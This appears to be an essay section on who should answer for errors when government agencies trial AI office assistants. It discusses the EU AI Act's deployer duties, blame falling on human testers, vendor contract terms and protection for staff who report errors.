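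Organisations can also shift responsibility to users without punishing anyone. Choroszewicz and Rannisto saw such a shift in the Finnish guidance project, and they don't report that anyone was disciplined.

People may expect blame even where it is rare. Tech Policy Press reports that nearly half of American workers hide their use of AI to avoid judgment. If testers also hide their use, their agency will hear about fewer errors. The expectation of blame can therefore do harm even if the agency never blames anyone.

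The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that organisations give testers the job of catching errors without always giving them the means, which is unfair whether or not anyone is punished. Somebody would have to examine complaints, appraisals and disciplinary records from many trials to find out how often testers suffer for errors they couldn't have caught.

### What the AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act places its duties on organisations. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. In a trial, the agency is the deployer, not the claims specialist who types the questions.

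Article 4 is the provision most relevant to office assistants, because it applies regardless of how risky a system is. The version that has applied since February 2025 requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. These measures must take account of employees' knowledge and experience and the context in which they use the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. The 2026 amendments grew out of that proposal, so an agency should check the current wording before relying on the original.

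Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These are close to the abilities that testers lose because of opacity, though the Act doesn't use Choroszewicz's terms. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and the article doesn't guarantee that overseers will catch a given error.

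Article 26 requires an agency that deploys a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The agency must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if the system presents a serious enough risk. Before using the system in the workplace, it must inform the affected employees and their representatives.

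These high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agency that runs a trial this winter therefore doesn't have to comply with Article 26 yet.

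Many office assistants will stay outside these rules even after 2027. The Act's list includes systems intended to help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. But classification depends largely on the provider's intended purpose, and a vendor that sells an assistant for drafting and searching in any office doesn't intend it for benefit decisions. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, unless they profile people.

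The claims specialist's assistant is hard to classify. The exemption may apply if it only finds the circular on backdating, but an assistant that suggests how much to pay a particular applicant looks much more like a high-risk system. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An agency that connects a general assistant to its benefit guidance and tells staff to ask it about eligibility could therefore take on duties it lacks the capacity to meet.

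The boundary also means that the law will require competent and supported overseers for a specialised eligibility tool, but may impose hardly any such requirements when an employee informally uses a general assistant for the same question. This is odd, because the assistant's vendor probably never tested it on the agency's rules.

### Who should answer instead

The assistant can't answer for its own errors. Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability depends on penalties that people want to avoid, such as losing a job or a promotion. A developer can delete or alter any part of a system that responds to penalties, so punishing the system would achieve nothing. If an agency blames the assistant anyway, it creates what they call an "ethics sink", in which responsibility disappears because it was assigned to something that can't bear it.

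Their framework for preventing this has three rules. An agency should maintain clear and just human lines of accountability, ensure that people can verify the system's outputs, and introduce AI only where it doesn't undermine the bureaucracy's legitimacy or long-term stability. They don't think anyone can legitimately be credited or blamed for an output that no human can verify as right or wrong within a predefined range of certainty. They also require that the people who answer for outcomes have room to decide for themselves. People in a moral crumple zone can be penalized but don't have that room.

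Schmitz and Bryson also describe a bargain in which ordinary officials accept limits on their discretion and, in return, bear little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. Schmitz and Bryson don't discuss trials, but a trial can upset this bargain. The agency is at fault if the specialist follows official guidance that is wrong, but if she follows an AI assistant that her manager asked her to test, it is unclear whether she has followed procedure. The agency can restore her protection by stating in writing which checks it expects for each type of task, and that an employee who makes those checks has done her job.

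The framework helps rule out bad arrangements but gives less guidance on which person should answer for a particular error. The National proposes that a named person should always answer for the outcome of the most important decisions, which gives the applicant someone to turn to. But if that person is simply the specialist who signed the letter, the proposal creates the problem Elish describes. The proposal is more useful if the agency names a manager who can change the workload, restrict the assistant or stop the trial.

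The National also suggests that systems should prompt a person to actively confirm at key points. A confirmation screen that shows the circular and its date could help the specialist notice an error, whereas a button that only says "I have checked this answer" would mostly create a record that could be used against her. Elish discusses a similar 2015 proposal by Tesla, in which drivers would approve an automatic lane change by using the turn signal.

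A fairer arrangement would make whoever could have prevented a fault answer for it, and leave the specialist only the duties she can perform. The table applies this to some possible faults in the housing allowance case.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What the specialist still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody added the new circular | The unit that maintains the collection | To report the gap if she notices it |
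| The vendor changed the model without notice | The vendor | To report that familiar questions now get different answers |
| The target left one minute to check each letter | The manager who set the target | To say that a proper check takes longer |
| Summaries often omitted medical letters, and nobody had sampled them | The person in charge of the trial | To make the checks the agency has specified |
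| The specialist had time to open the circular and didn't | The specialist | To correct the letter and explain her mistake |

Often nobody will know which row applies, because the faults look alike from the outside. The agency should then answer by default, since it chose to use the assistant on real applications, can estimate how many errors to expect, and can spread the cost over thousands of cases. The applicant shouldn't have to wait for an investigation into whether the search or the model failed. The agency could repair the harm at once, for instance by not reclaiming money the applicant spent in good faith, if the law allows this, and pursue the vendor later.

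Even if the agency always compensates the applicant, it can still hold a careless employee to account, so testers have a reason to keep checking. Proving carelessness is a harder problem. The agency can check logs to see whether the specialist opened the circular, but that means monitoring her closely, and she may learn to open documents without reading them. Occasional reviews by a colleague who knows the work would probably give a fairer picture.

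Vendors need a financial reason to reduce errors, and product liability law is unlikely to provide it here. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, covers software, but it compensates for injury, property damage and lost data, not for a wrongly calculated benefit. The contract therefore has to provide most of the incentive. If a vendor promises an error rate of at most 2% and the agency finds errors in 50 of 1,000 letters, the contract could require the vendor to pay for correcting the 30 errors above the limit. At five hours each, that is 150 hours of work. The vendor may blame the agency's documents for the errors, so the parties should agree beforehand on a fixed test collection and on who marks the answers. A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause, but several agencies could negotiate together.

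Managers' duties are easier to arrange because nobody outside the agency has to consent to them. An agency can apply Article 26's standard of competence, training, authority and support to its office assistants without waiting for the law to require it. Authority should include the right to refuse to use the tool in a particular case. A specialist who has to justify every refusal but never an acceptance has less control than the guidelines suggest.

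None of this works if testers conceal errors. In aviation, which supplied one of Elish's main cases, EU rules partly address this problem by protecting staff who report safety incidents caused by their own honest mistakes, but not those who acted with gross negligence or broke the rules on purpose. An agency could adopt the same distinction for a trial. A specialist who discovers she has sent a wrong limit could then report it the same day, before the applicant spends the money.

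Existing whistleblower protection is too narrow to cover most errors that testers report. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but an outdated answer about housing allowance, for example, is usually not a breach. The agency therefore needs to promise in writing not to use reports of such errors in appraisals or disciplinary cases. Testers should send their reports to the person or body outside the project team that applies the trial's stopping rule.
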